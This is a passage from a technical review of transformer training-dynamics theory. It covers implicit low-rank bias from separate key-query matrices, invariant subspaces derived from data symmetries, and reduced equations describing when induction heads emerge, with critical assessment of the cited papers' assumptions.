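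Earlier work had shown that training a merged key-query matrix implicitly minimises its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Sheen and colleagues prove that training separate key and query matrices implicitly minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, of their product. Minimising the nuclear norm favours low-rank matrices.

For example, let $W$ be diagonal with entries $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and let the data impose the single condition $\beta_1+\tfrac12\beta_2\ge1$. The Frobenius norm is smallest at $(0.8,\,0.4)$, which uses both features, while the nuclear norm is smallest at $(1,\,0)$, which uses only the stronger one. On a new sequence where only the second feature marks the right token, the merged model would still score that token above the others, but the separate model would not.

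The cause is again that separately trained weights grow in proportion to their size. With one constraint whose coefficients are $B_j$, merged training from zero keeps $\beta_j$ proportional to $B_j$. With separate diagonal weights, the solution is $\beta_j=\omega^2\sinh(2B_jI)$, where $\omega$ sets the size of the starting weights and $I$ is the accumulated training signal. For $B=(1,\tfrac12)$, the ratio $\beta_1/\beta_2$ stays at 2 in the merged model, but in the separate model it is about 148 at $I=5$ and keeps rising.

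The theorem starts from nonzero factors whose key-query product is zero, so the initialisation is unbalanced. The low-rank preference still appears because the weights eventually grow far beyond the initial mismatch. Other conditions are more restrictive. All the wrong tokens in a sequence must have the same score, the initial loss must be small, and the key dimension must be at least as large as the token dimension. The proof also assumes that the limiting direction exists. For matrices that are not diagonal, the starting weights must also align with the data, and the best tokens of different sequences must be orthogonal. The result identifies a mechanism that favours low rank, but it does not establish that ordinary randomly initialised heads converge to the minimum-nuclear-norm solution.

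Weight decay produces a similar difference more directly. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) derives the bound

$$\|AB^\top\|_*\le\tfrac12\left(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2\right),$$

where the left side is the nuclear norm of the product and the norms on the right are Frobenius norms. Balanced factors attain equality, so penalising the squared size of two separate factors amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of their product. Penalising a merged matrix shrinks every direction by a similar proportion instead.

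With a decay strength of 0.3, merged weights fitted to the two scalar targets minimise $\tfrac12(s-w)^2+0.15\,w^2$ and end at 0.77 and 0.19. Separate factors effectively minimise $\tfrac12(s-w)^2+0.3\,|w|$ and end at 0.7 and exactly 0, so the weaker direction disappears. Merging two matrices while keeping the usual weight decay therefore changes the minimum of the loss as well as the path towards it.

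### What survives merging

Merged training stops where $G=0$. Separate weights with the same product also stop there, because both $\dot W_O$ and $\dot W_V$ vanish. But separate weights can also stop where $G$ is not zero, for example when both factors are zero. Analysing only the merged matrix can therefore reveal all the global minima but miss the saddle points (unstable resting points) that slow training down.

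In the regression task, merged and separate weights reach the same predictor by the end of training, which is the optimal preconditioned gradient step that Ahn and colleagues found. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) supports this with a direct comparison in linear attention, where merged and separate key and query weights converged to a similar diagonal structure when data was plentiful. The separate weights generalised better with fewer than $D^2$ training prompts. Both forms had similar training curves, so separate weights do not produce visible stages in every set-up.

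Some conclusions about attention patterns hold whether the key and query matrices are merged or trained separately. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study a head that must copy the previous token, the first half of an induction head. They treat learning as Bayesian inference and calculate which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a random prior over the weights. The merged and separate forms give different priors over the key-query matrix, but they give the same prior over attention patterns when the model's width is much larger than the sequence length.

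In wide models, the main finding of Lavie and colleagues should therefore not depend on merging. As the training set grows, softmax attention jumps to the copying pattern at about 300 sequences, whereas linear attention first attends to all tokens equally and then shifts gradually towards copying. The jump also occurred in training with Adam. The theory concerns which solution the data favour, regardless of whether an optimiser reaches it, so it doesn't justify merging the matrices in a claim about training time.

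A result derived with merged weight matrices needs correcting if it concerns how long a plateau lasts, how many times the loss drops, the order in which a model learns directions, how sharp attention is at a given loss, or which of several equally good solutions training reaches. For gradient flow from a balanced start, a theorist can keep the merged coordinates and replace $G$ by $G(W^\top W)^{1/2}+(WW^\top)^{1/2}G$. This reproduces the dynamics of separate weights exactly, but the equation is harder to work with.

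Recent work still usually merges the weight matrices, and Goel and colleagues do so while citing the finding that merged and separate matrices can follow markedly different training trajectories. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) merges the keys and queries of linear attention and also sets the value matrix to the identity. The prediction is then linear in the one remaining matrix, so the squared loss is convex. This model has no product of trained weights to cause even the single plateau seen in the merged model above, so its smooth learning is little evidence about whether separate weights would learn in stages.

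Some questions cannot be asked in the merged model at all. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, use the staged drops of separate rank-one heads to study sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that evaluates the gradient at a nearby point of higher loss. They conclude that SAM spreads learning time more evenly over the directions than gradient descent does. Their approximate equation for the start of each stage is

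$$\dot v=\lambda^2v^2-\frac{2\rho}{\sqrt3}\,\lambda^2v,$$

where $\rho$ is the distance to the nearby point. Setting $\rho=0$ gives back the gradient-descent equation.

This equation supports the conclusion only weakly. The factor $\lambda^2$ multiplies both terms, so at any $v$ SAM slows all directions by the same proportion, and the times become more even only because the final sizes of the weights differ. A head that starts below $2\rho/\sqrt3$ would shrink, so the equation works only if $\rho$ is smaller than the already small starting weights.

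Gangavarapu and colleagues then repeated late-learned examples more often when fine-tuning language models on mathematical problems, and reported relative accuracy gains of up to 18%. These gains show that the resampling can help, but do not confirm that those models learn one eigenvector at a time.

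## Proving that gradient descent stays inside the restricted form

When a restriction is imposed by hand, the weights satisfy it whatever the gradient is. The full architecture could produce the training run described by the reduced equations only if the run starts inside the restricted set and the gradient never points out of it.

### The out-of-set gradient test

Let $S$ be the set of allowed weights. Suppose that $S$ is a linear subspace, as it is when a restriction sets some weights to zero or ties a matrix to a multiple of a fixed pattern. Let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto $S$. Training under the restriction follows $\dot\theta=-P\,\nabla L(\theta)$, while training without it follows $\dot\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)$. The two agree for every start in $S$ exactly if

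$$(I-P)\,\nabla L(\theta)=0\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ in }S.$$

If this component is nonzero at a point that training reaches, the restricted equations describe a different system.

The earlier two-weight example, $L(w,z)=\tfrac12(1-w-z)^2+\tfrac12z^2$ with $z$ fixed at zero, fails the test. At $z=0$ the derivative with respect to $z$ is $-(1-w)$, so gradient descent on the full model moves $z$ away from zero whenever $w\neq 1$. The loss $\tfrac12(1-w-z^2)^2$ passes because its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-2z(1-w-z^2)$, which is zero at $z=0$ for every $w$.

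The gradient has to be calculated at the points that training passes through, not only after training. The first loss has its minimum at $w=1$, $z=0$, so the whole gradient is zero there and the restriction appears to hold even if gradients earlier in training break it.

Gradient descent can leave a curved set that gradient flow preserves. In the scalar model $w=uv$, gradient flow keeps $u^2-v^2$ constant, so the curve $u^2-v^2=1$ is invariant. A gradient-descent step of size $\eta$ changes $u$ to $u+\eta gv$ and $v$ to $v+\eta gu$, where $g$ is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to $w$. This multiplies $u^2-v^2$ by $1-\eta^2g^2$, so a step from the curve leaves it whenever $g\neq0$. Linear subspaces avoid this problem because if the current point and the update both lie in the subspace, so does their sum, however large the step.

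Sometimes a theorist can directly calculate the component of the gradient that points out of the set. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) does so for a regression task in which one token, at an unknown position, determines the answer. A hidden direction $k^*$ marks that token, and a second hidden direction $v^*$ carries the answer. Training adjusts a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$, which are described by seven numbers: their four overlaps with $k^*$ and $v^*$, their two squared lengths, and their overlap with each other.

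In the restricted set, three of these numbers are zero: the key vector has no overlap with $v^*$, the value vector has none with $k^*$, and $k$ and $v$ are orthogonal. The derivative with respect to the first overlap is an average over a product of three factors. Flipping the sign of everything the value vector reads flips the sign of each factor, and so of the product. Both signs are equally likely, so the average is zero. Similar parity arguments show that the other two derivatives are also zero. The three numbers therefore stay at zero, which leaves equations for the other four, and the key and value vectors both still train.

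### How symmetry confines the gradient

Direct calculation becomes impractical when a model has thousands of weights, but a symmetry argument can replace it. Let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix acting on the whole weight vector, and suppose that $L(R\theta)=L(\theta)$ for every $\theta$.

1. Differentiating both sides gives $R^\top\nabla L(R\theta)=\nabla L(\theta)$.
2. Multiplying by $R$ gives $\nabla L(R\theta)=R\,\nabla L(\theta)$, because $RR^\top=I$.
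3. Now take weights that $R$ leaves unchanged, so that $R\theta=\theta$. Then $\nabla L(\theta)=R\,\nabla L(\theta)$, and $R$ leaves the gradient unchanged too.
4. The next weights, $\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, are therefore also unchanged by $R$, and the argument repeats at every later step.

Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, apply this argument to a whole group of such changes. The weights that every member of the group leaves unchanged form a linear subspace, and gradient descent that starts there stays there. This subspace always contains the all-zero weights, since a linear map sends zero to zero, so starting at zero is a convenient assumption for such proofs.

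The change must be orthogonal. The loss that failed the test also has a symmetry, because replacing $(w,z)$ by $(w+2z,\,-z)$ leaves both $1-w-z$ and $z^2$ unchanged. This map fixes exactly the points with $z=0$, but the gradient points out of that set. Step 2 does not hold for this map because it distorts lengths and angles.

A symmetry can come from the architecture or from the data. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, study sets that gradient flow never leaves for any data set and any smooth (analytic) loss function. One of their examples is a network with two neurons,

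$$F(x)=a_1e^{w_1x}+a_2e^{w_2x}.$$

Swapping the two neurons does not change the network's output, so neurons that start equal stay equal, and the network then behaves like a single neuron with twice the output. Zhao and colleagues prove that the only invariant sets of this network that do not depend on data or loss are the set where the two neurons are equal, its complement and the whole space. Because the complement is invariant, neurons that start out different never become equal in finite time, although they may approach each other.

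The corresponding symmetry of a transformer exchanges two heads and only produces duplicate heads. A more specific form, such as an induction head with most of its weights at zero, also requires symmetric data, so the result holds only for data with that symmetry.

### A matrix that survives every flip and swap

A short lemma uses symmetries in the data to simplify the weight matrices. If a square matrix $A$ satisfies $EAE^\top=A$ for every $E$ that flips the sign of one coordinate or swaps two coordinates, then $A$ is a multiple of the identity.

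For a 2 × 2 matrix, flipping the second coordinate and swapping the two coordinates give

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}a&-b\\-c&d\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}d&c\\b&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

If flipping the sign of one coordinate leaves the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}$ unchanged, then $b=c=0$. If swapping the two coordinates also leaves it unchanged, then $a=d$. The same argument works in any dimension. Flipping coordinate $j$ changes the sign of every off-diagonal entry in row $j$ and column $j$, so those entries must be zero. Swapping coordinates $i$ and $j$ exchanges two diagonal entries, so they must be equal. A 64 × 64 matrix with these symmetries therefore has one free parameter instead of 4,096.

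Wu and Cao designed their positional encodings to have this symmetry. Their model finds the nearest neighbours of a query one at a time, writing out each before looking for the next. Every example carries a positional vector with a single nonzero entry, whose random place and sign supply the swaps and flips. When training starts from zero, the weights stay in a two-dimensional subspace, even though the full matrices have many more entries. Wu and Cao still merge the key and query matrices by hand, and list this as a limitation of their analysis.

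### Nineteen numbers for an induction head

Muşat and colleagues apply the argument to their two-layer model with item-label prompts from the first section. Item $a_i$ carries a positional vector $p_i$, and its label $b_i$ carries $Mp_i$, where $M$ swaps the vector's two halves. A head can therefore use $M$ to find the item that belongs to a label. Each layer appends its result to the residual stream instead of adding it, which keeps different kinds of information in separate blocks.

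The theorem has three main assumptions:

- All weights start at zero.
- Every step uses the gradient of the population loss.
- The data distribution stays the same if one rotates all items and labels together, or all positional vectors.

Under these assumptions, the weight matrices keep the same block form throughout training. Blocks that compare items or labels with each other are multiples of the identity, and blocks that compare positional vectors with each other have the form $\alpha I+\beta M$. Blocks that compare items or labels with positional vectors are zero.

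| Matrix | Blocks of size $D\times D$ | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First key-query matrix | 4 | 3 |
| Second key-query matrix | 16 | 12 |
| Output matrix | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 19 |

For example, the second key-query matrix has four blocks that compare items and labels, each described by one number, and four that compare positions, each described by two.

The proof follows what happens to the gradient when the data rotate.

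1. Rotate all items and labels by an orthogonal matrix $E$ and all positional vectors by an orthogonal matrix $F$. Choose $F$ so that $FM=MF$, which preserves the link between items and labels.
2. If the weights already have the stated form, no attention score changes, because rotations preserve dot products. For instance, $\alpha_1(Ea_i)^\top(Ea_j)=\alpha_1a_i^\top a_j$.
3. The output rotates by $E$. So does the correct label, and the squared error stays the same.
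4. Let $G$ be a block of the gradient. On the rotated prompt it becomes $EGE^\top$ if the block compares items or labels, $FGF^\top$ if it compares positions, and $EGF^\top$ or $FGE^\top$ if it mixes them.
5. Rotated prompts are as likely as the originals, so the average of each block must equal its rotated version.

The lemma implies that the average item-label blocks are multiples of the identity. For the mixed blocks, taking $E=I$ and $F=-I$ gives $G=-G$, so they are zero. For the positional blocks, the lemma applies to each quarter of the matrix, and swapping the two halves of the vectors shows that opposite quarters are equal, so these blocks have the form $\alpha I+\beta M$. Zero weights have the required form, and every update preserves it for any step size.

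The proof uses rotations only to flip signs and swap coordinates, so it doesn't need full rotational symmetry and would also work for vectors whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. But it needs the population loss, because the gradient of a finite batch will usually point slightly out of the set.

Muşat and colleagues checked the result by training the model with stochastic gradient descent on batches of 512 prompts. At $D=16$ the three matrices have 7,168 weights. Images of these weights at three stages of training, for prompts with 4, 8 and 16 pairs, show the predicted blocks and diagonals. Images from several stages are better evidence than a picture of the final weights alone, but the comparison is visual and does not measure how much of the weights lies outside the 19 dimensions.

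#### The smaller set of three

The three numbers that form the induction head grow much larger than the other 16. Muşat and colleagues then analyse a model in which only these three are trained. The theorem does not justify this further restriction, and the three-number set fails the gradient test at the first step.

When all weights are zero, both layers attend uniformly and pass the same average of the prompt's items and labels to the final position. The output matrix has a coefficient $\gamma_2$ for the first layer's average and a coefficient $\gamma_3$ for the second layer's. The average contains the correct label, so both coefficients receive the same nonzero gradient, but the three-number model trains only $\gamma_3$ and holds $\gamma_2$ at zero.

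This changes the early part of training. As long as attention is uniform and no other coefficient contributes, the output is $\gamma_2+\gamma_3$ times the average. For orthonormal inputs, the best value of this sum is 1. In the three-number model, $\gamma_3$ has to reach 1 by itself, while two free coefficients starting at zero would each rise to ½.

Muşat and colleagues found that training the model with only the three numbers free gave very similar curves for the weights and the loss, although the induction head appeared slightly earlier. Their formulas for when the induction head emerges therefore rely on a restriction supported by experiments, within a larger set that gradient descent provably does not leave.

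### From one task to a class of tasks

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extend the method to what they call block-list tasks. The prompt is a list of blocks of at most $k$ tokens, and the model must predict the token that continues the last block. The class includes several standard tests:

- In associative recall, the prompt AB, CD, A calls for B.
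- In two-hop induction, the prompt AB, BC, A calls for C, because the model has to follow two links.
- In an in-context trigram task, the prompt ABC, ADE, AB calls for C, because two tokens have to match instead of one.

The vocabulary has common and rare tokens. Common tokens come in fixed pairs, so a model can memorise that "salt" usually goes with "pepper". The embeddings of rare tokens change with every sequence, so the model cannot memorise their associations. Each block also receives a random positional offset, as if unrelated text of unknown length separated the blocks.

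#### The basis matrices

Under these symmetries, a key-query matrix in the first layer can make only a few useful comparisons, each corresponding to one basis matrix.

| Basis matrix | Token that the head looks for |
|---|---|
| $I_t$ | The same token |
| $C$ | The usual partner of the current token |
| $I_p$ | A token at the same position |
| $T,\dots,T^{k-1}$ | A token $1,\dots,k-1$ steps back in the same block |

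Each head uses a fixed output-value matrix to copy what it attends to into its own part of the residual stream. A head in a later layer can apply the same comparisons to the original embeddings or to these copies, on both the query and key sides. An induction head, for example, compares the current token with the copy that an earlier head made of the preceding token.

The confinement theorem shows that when a model's key-query and output matrices are combinations of these basis matrices, the gradient of the population loss is also such a combination. Gradient descent that starts in this set therefore never leaves it.

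For blocks of two tokens and a model with two layers of one head each, the count is 28:

- The first layer has 4 comparisons.
- The second has $2\times4\times2=16$, since the query and the key can each use the original embedding or the first head's copy.
- The output matrix has $2\times4=8$. It can predict a token itself or its partner, and it can read that token from the original embedding, from either head's copy, or from the second head's copy of the first head's copy.

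In the paper's experiments, these 28 numbers take the place of about 49,000 weights.

#### Why the gradient stays in their span

The proof has the same structure as the one for 19 numbers, but relabelling tokens takes the place of rotating them. Exchange one pair of common tokens with another, or the two members of a pair. The task stays the same, the attention scores do not change, and the output changes its labels along with the correct answer. The average gradient must therefore survive every such relabelling. With two pairs of tokens, a matrix that does so has the form

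$$\begin{pmatrix}d&p&o&o\\p&d&o&o\\o&o&d&p\\o&o&p&d\end{pmatrix}=(d-o)\,I+(p-o)\,C+o\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top .$$

The token matrix has one value for a token and itself, one for a token and its partner, and one for all other combinations. If the embeddings sum to zero, the last term has no effect, which leaves $I$ and $C$. For positions, shifting the offsets rotates the sinusoidal position vectors. These rotations, together with further properties of the sinusoids, leave only $I_p$ and the powers of $T$.

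The paper's assumptions about the embeddings, read literally, contradict each other. It requires the embeddings of common tokens to be orthogonal and to sum to zero, but nonzero orthogonal vectors cannot sum to zero. This is easy to fix for common tokens, because relabelling them requires only that their embeddings have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles. For example, 16 vectors of equal length with pairwise cosine similarity $-1/15$ meet this requirement and sum to zero. For rare tokens, the last term in the proof vanishes only approximately, in the limit of many dimensions.

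#### What the theorem still holds fixed

The theorem applies only to a transformer whose key and query matrices are merged, whose embeddings are fixed and orthonormal, and whose output-value matrices are fixed projections into mutually orthogonal subspaces. These projections make the model very wide, because every chain of heads needs its own copy of the embedding space. In the experiments, the embeddings have a width of 32, and the full model has a width of 128 with two single-head layers and 1,024 with five. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads would need $13^{12}$ copies, about 23 trillion. In a real model the subspaces overlap, and the theorem does not describe the resulting interference.

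Musat and colleagues sketch an extension to trainable value matrices but say that it is not a proof. They also argue that the result carries over to models with MLPs and layer normalisation. For MLPs, their argument requires the nonlinear function to commute with rotations of the positional vectors, which it generally does not. For example, a quarter turn takes $(1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$, which $\max(0,\cdot)$ leaves unchanged, but applying $\max(0,\cdot)$ first gives $(1,0)$, which the turn takes to $(0,1)$. So the extension does not hold as stated for MLPs that process positional information.

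The data assumptions matter at least as much. If associations run only one way, as from a first name to a surname, the two members of a pair are not interchangeable. The number of token comparisons then increases from two to five, and by the same count the two-layer set grows from 28 dimensions to 55. Each loss of symmetry allows more gradient directions. Natural language has hardly any exact symmetries, since exchanging "the" with "cat" changes almost every sentence. If no relabelling preserves the data, the theorem allows every token-to-token matrix and so no longer restricts the token part of the weights.

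### How memorised associations weaken the gradient

Inside the invariant set, the two-layer model can make predictions in two ways. It can build an induction head from three coordinates: $\alpha$ for attending one step back, $\beta$ for matching and $\gamma$ for the output. Or it can memorise pairs, using a single output coordinate, $\delta$, to predict the current token's usual partner without attending to the context. The second method is quicker to learn.

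Once the model has memorised the pairs, it has little left to learn from prompts that they answer correctly. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries with rare tokens, and $f_v$ the share of common-token queries whose correct answer differs from the usual partner. Musat and colleagues prove that memorisation multiplies the gradient along the induction-head direction by approximately

$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v .$$

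For $f_r=0.1$ and $f_v=0.2$, the three kinds of query contribute as follows.

| Query | Share | Memorised answer | Gradient for the induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 10% | None | Kept |
| Common token, usual partner | 72% | Right | Almost zero |
| Common token, other partner | 18% | Wrong | Kept |

The factor is $0.1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$. If it applied throughout training, the induction head would take about 3.6 times as long to form. But if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long prompt, the gradient is about $b$ times larger, so two occurrences would raise the factor to about 0.56.

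The formula holds in the limit of a large vocabulary and a fully learned $\delta$. The proof also assumes that the usual partner of the queried token does not appear elsewhere in the prompt. Dropping this assumption adds an error of order $n(1-f_r)/c$, where $n$ is the number of blocks and $c$ the number of common tokens. The paper's experiments use four blocks and 16 common tokens, so at $f_r=0.1$ this error is about 0.225. That is nearly as large as the factor of 0.28, which is therefore only a rough guide for a model this small.

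The main experiment tests the suppression only weakly. It uses rare tokens 90% of the time, so the predicted factor is at least 0.9 whatever the value of $f_v$.

### Training with four numbers

An experiment by Musat and colleagues tests whether a few coordinates can describe training. They trained a two-layer model of width 128 for 250 steps on prompts with four pairs and a query. The model kept the theory's merged key-query matrices, fixed projections and orthogonal embeddings. Of the 28 coordinates, only $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ grew appreciably.

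They then removed parts of the trained weights and measured accuracy on two kinds of prompt. One contains only rare tokens, so the model must use the context. The other contains only common tokens and leaves the answer out of the context, so the model must rely on memory.

| Coordinates kept | Training loss | Accuracy from context | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1.41 | 77% | 22% |
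| $\alpha,\beta,\gamma,\delta$ | 1.06 | 76% | 14% |
| $\alpha,\beta,\gamma$ | 1.03 | 75% | 10% |
| $\delta$ | 4.34 | 1% | 99% |
| $\alpha,\gamma$ | 3.99 | 5% | 0% |

The three induction-head coordinates account for nearly all of the model's ability to use the context, and removing any one of them destroys it. The coordinate $\delta$ alone gives almost perfect recall from memory, but the full model reaches only 22%, presumably because the induction head outweighs $\delta$ on these prompts. Removing the remaining weights lowers the loss from 1.41 to 1.06, so they also hurt performance.

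In the constrained-training experiment, Musat and colleagues repeated the run and set everything except the four coordinates to zero after each step. The two abilities emerged in much the same way as before. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it proves that gradient descent stays inside the 28-dimensional set, not the four-dimensional one. As in the three-number model, uniform attention gives both heads the same average, so the output coordinate that reads the first head's copy initially receives the same gradient as $\gamma$. The close match is an empirical result from a single random seed.

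A three-layer model can build an induction head from any two of its layers. Musat and colleagues restricted such a model to seven coordinates, again by projecting after every step, and trained it from several thousand starting points that differed in two of those coordinates. The pair of layers that formed the induction head depended on the starting point, with sharp boundaries between some of the outcomes. Large starting values for a circuit's own coordinates were not always enough for it to form instead of the others. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 also needed a large starting value for a coordinate that belongs to the circuit in layers 2 and 3, perhaps because that circuit suppressed the third one.

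Projecting trained weights onto the invariant set can also show what a smaller restriction would miss. For five-layer models trained on two-hop induction, Musat and colleagues removed one coordinate at a time as long as the loss stayed below a chosen limit. The remaining circuits contained a few directions beyond the minimum needed for the task. These directions slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens, and a restriction to the minimal circuit would have excluded them.

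Musat and colleagues prove that the 28-dimensional set is invariant, but not that it is attracting. In their experiments, the weights became more closely aligned with the set during training. But alignment can increase because the part of the weights inside the set grows, even if the part outside never shrinks, so the increase does not show that training corrects small departures from the set.

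## Solving the reduced equations

When a restriction leaves only a few free numbers, a theorist can often write the loss as an explicit function of them. The derivatives of that function give the training equations, which the theorist solves to predict what the model learns first and how long it takes. Muşat and colleagues do this for the three numbers that form their induction head, holding the other 16 numbers of the invariant set at zero.

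### The loss of a three-number induction head

The prompt has $N$ item-label pairs and ends with a repeated item, the query. In the first layer, $\alpha$ is each label's score for its own item. In the second, $\beta$ scales the query's score for the matching label, and $\gamma$ scales the output.

All items, labels and positional vectors are orthonormal, the query always repeats the last item, and no token may attend to itself. The last label can then attend to $2N-1$ earlier tokens. Its item has score $\alpha$ and the others have score 0, so the item's share of the attention is

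$$a=\frac{e^\alpha}{e^\alpha+2N-2}.$$

No other label carries the query's item, so in the second layer the right label has score $\beta a$ and every other token has score 0. With $s=e^{\beta a}$, the loss is

$$L=1-\frac{2\gamma s}{s+2N-1}+\gamma^2\,\frac{s^2+2N-1}{(s+2N-1)^2}.$$

Gradient flow on this loss gives three coupled equations. For long prompts, and as long as attention is close to uniform, they simplify to

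$$\dot\gamma\approx\frac{1-\gamma}{N},\qquad \dot\beta\approx\frac{\gamma\,e^\alpha}{2N^2},\qquad \dot\alpha\approx\beta\,\dot\beta .$$

The output number $\gamma$ can grow before any attention pattern exists, because the average of all items and labels contains the right label with weight $1/(2N)$. The gradient of $\beta$ contains this factor twice, because the right label gets only $1/(2N)$ of the query's attention and the matching item makes up only about $1/(2N)$ of the content at that label's position. The gradient of $\alpha$ is zero until $\beta$ has grown, because copying the items better in the first layer does not reduce the loss while the second layer ignores them.

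| Stage | Rate of $\gamma$ | Rate of $\beta$ | Rate of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three below ½ | Order $1/N$ | At most order $1/N^2$ | At most order $1/N^2$ |
| $\gamma$ above ½ | Levels off | Order $1/N^2$ | Smaller than that of $\beta$ |
| $\gamma$ and $\beta$ above ½ | Stays bounded | Order $1/N^2$ | Order $1/N^2$ |

### The order and the times

Muşat and colleagues define a number as having emerged when it first reaches ½. They prove that $\gamma$ emerges first, after a time of order $N$, followed by $\beta$ and then $\alpha$, both after times of order $N^2$. (The summary that opens their proof swaps the names $\alpha$ and $\gamma$.) The theorem gives only the orders of growth, but the simplified equations also give the constants.

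| Event | Time for long prompts | Effect of doubling $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ reaches ½ | $0.69\,N$ | Twice as long |
| $\beta$ reaches ½ | $0.96\,N^2$ | Four times as long |
| $\alpha$ reaches ½ | $1.71\,N^2$ | Four times as long |
| The loss drops | About $2.5\,N^2$ | Four times as long |

The last row matters because all three numbers reach ½ well before the model can do the task. With 16 pairs, when $\alpha$ reaches ½, the correct label receives 3.3% of the query's attention, compared with 3.1% under uniform attention, and the loss has fallen only from 0.969 to 0.965. The emergence of in-context learning, as the theorem defines it, therefore occurs on the plateau before the loss drops. The quadratic law still holds, since the time to the drop is also proportional to $N^2$.

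The order of the two attention numbers is less robust. The exact equations for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have the same ratio throughout training as in the formula $\dot\alpha=\beta\dot\beta\,(2N-2)/(e^\alpha+2N-2)$, and integrating it from zero gives

$$\alpha+\frac{e^\alpha-1}{2N-2}=\frac{\beta^2}{2}.$$

For long prompts, $\alpha$ is thus close to $\beta^2/2$, which is smaller than $\beta$ only while $\beta$ is below 2. With a threshold of 3 instead of ½, $\alpha$ would emerge before $\beta$. The claim that the second layer learns first holds early in training, where the theorem places its threshold.

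Two of the assumptions affect the times. The first is that the query repeats the last item. This is the slowest case for $\beta$, because the last label has the most tokens to average over. If the query repeats a random item out of 16, the initial gradient of $\beta$ is about 3.7 times as large, and this ratio grows roughly like $\ln N$. The second is the unit learning rate for the three numbers. In the model, $\gamma$ multiplies a $D\times D$ identity block, so gradient descent on the matrix changes $\gamma$ at $1/D$ of the speed in the equations. The same factor applies to $\alpha$ and $\beta$. At a fixed width this only rescales time, but orthonormal inputs require $D\ge2N$. If the width grows in proportion to the prompt, the number of steps at a given learning rate grows like $N^3$.

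Muşat and colleagues measured the emergence times in simulations with $D=256$, still training only the three numbers. Their plotted curves follow the predicted order and approach a quadratic in $N$. For $\alpha$ and $\beta$, they lowered the threshold to 0.1 to separate the curves, which makes the ratio of the two times about 4.3 for long prompts instead of 1.8.

A less restricted comparison comes from *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), which measured how long the loss stays on its plateau in an associative-recall task that needs an induction head. The fitted law is

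$$T=0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25},$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the number of pairs multiplies the time by 4.8, reasonably close to the predicted 4. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 1.7, an effect that the three-number model cannot produce, because with orthonormal inputs its loss depends only on $N$ and the three numbers.

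### A model that assumes its form

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) had already described the induction head with three numbers of the same kind. The task is again to label a query from item-label pairs, but the labels come from a fixed set of size $M$. Reddy trained a two-layer attention network followed by a three-layer classifier, and saw accuracy rise slowly and then jump. During the slow phase, the network learned to guess one of the labels in the prompt. With $M = 32$ and 8 pairs, this raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8.

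Reddy then wrote down a loss that contains the steps of an induction head, without deriving it from the network's weights. In the letters used above, it is

$$L=\log\!\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(M-N)e^{-z'}\right),$$

$$z=\gamma\,\frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N},\qquad z'=\gamma\,\frac{e^y}{e^y+2N},\qquad y=\beta\,\frac{e^\alpha}{e^\alpha+N}.$$

The term with $z$ counts the wrong labels in the prompt and the term with $z'$ counts the labels outside it. As in the squared loss of Muşat and colleagues, $\alpha$ is in an exponential nested inside another, and gradient descent from zero again increases $\gamma$ first. Once $\gamma$ is large enough, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ rise quickly and the loss falls abruptly.

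At the starting point, the slope of the loss in $\gamma$ is $-(M-N)/(M(2N+1))$, which is $-0.044$ for 32 labels and 8 pairs and zero when $M=N$. When $M=N$, every prompt contains every label, so guessing among the prompt's labels is no better than guessing among all labels, and the starting point is a saddle point. With eight labels and eight pairs, only two of six runs learned to use the context, while the other four slowly approached a worse solution. The full network also learned reliably for $M>N$ and unreliably for $M=N$. This agreement is stronger evidence for the assumed form than the similarity of the learning curves, because Reddy did not build the failure into the equations. The case cannot arise in the model of Muşat and colleagues, where labels are fresh random vectors and a prompt can never contain all of them.

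A posited model is weaker evidence about training times. Reddy uses a single value $N$ for the number of tokens that compete for a label's attention, although this number varies with the label's position, and omits the noise that the items add to the output. More importantly, the model doesn't determine how fast its three numbers should change relative to one another. Muşat and colleagues can compute these relative speeds because their numbers are coordinates of actual weight matrices. This advantage is partial because they justify dropping the remaining 16 coordinates by experiment.

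### Training one layer at a time

Even three coupled equations are hard to solve, and the equations for models with larger matrices are much harder. A common workaround is staged training, which trains one layer while the others stay frozen, then freezes that layer and trains the others. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) use it in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* to prove that a two-layer model learns which earlier token each token depends on.

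Each sequence has $T$ tokens from an alphabet of $S$ symbols. A hidden graph, the same for all sequences, assigns most positions one earlier position as a parent. A table of transition probabilities, drawn separately for each sequence, determines how a token depends on its parent. If every parent is the preceding position, the sequence is a Markov chain and the solution is an induction head that averages over all earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

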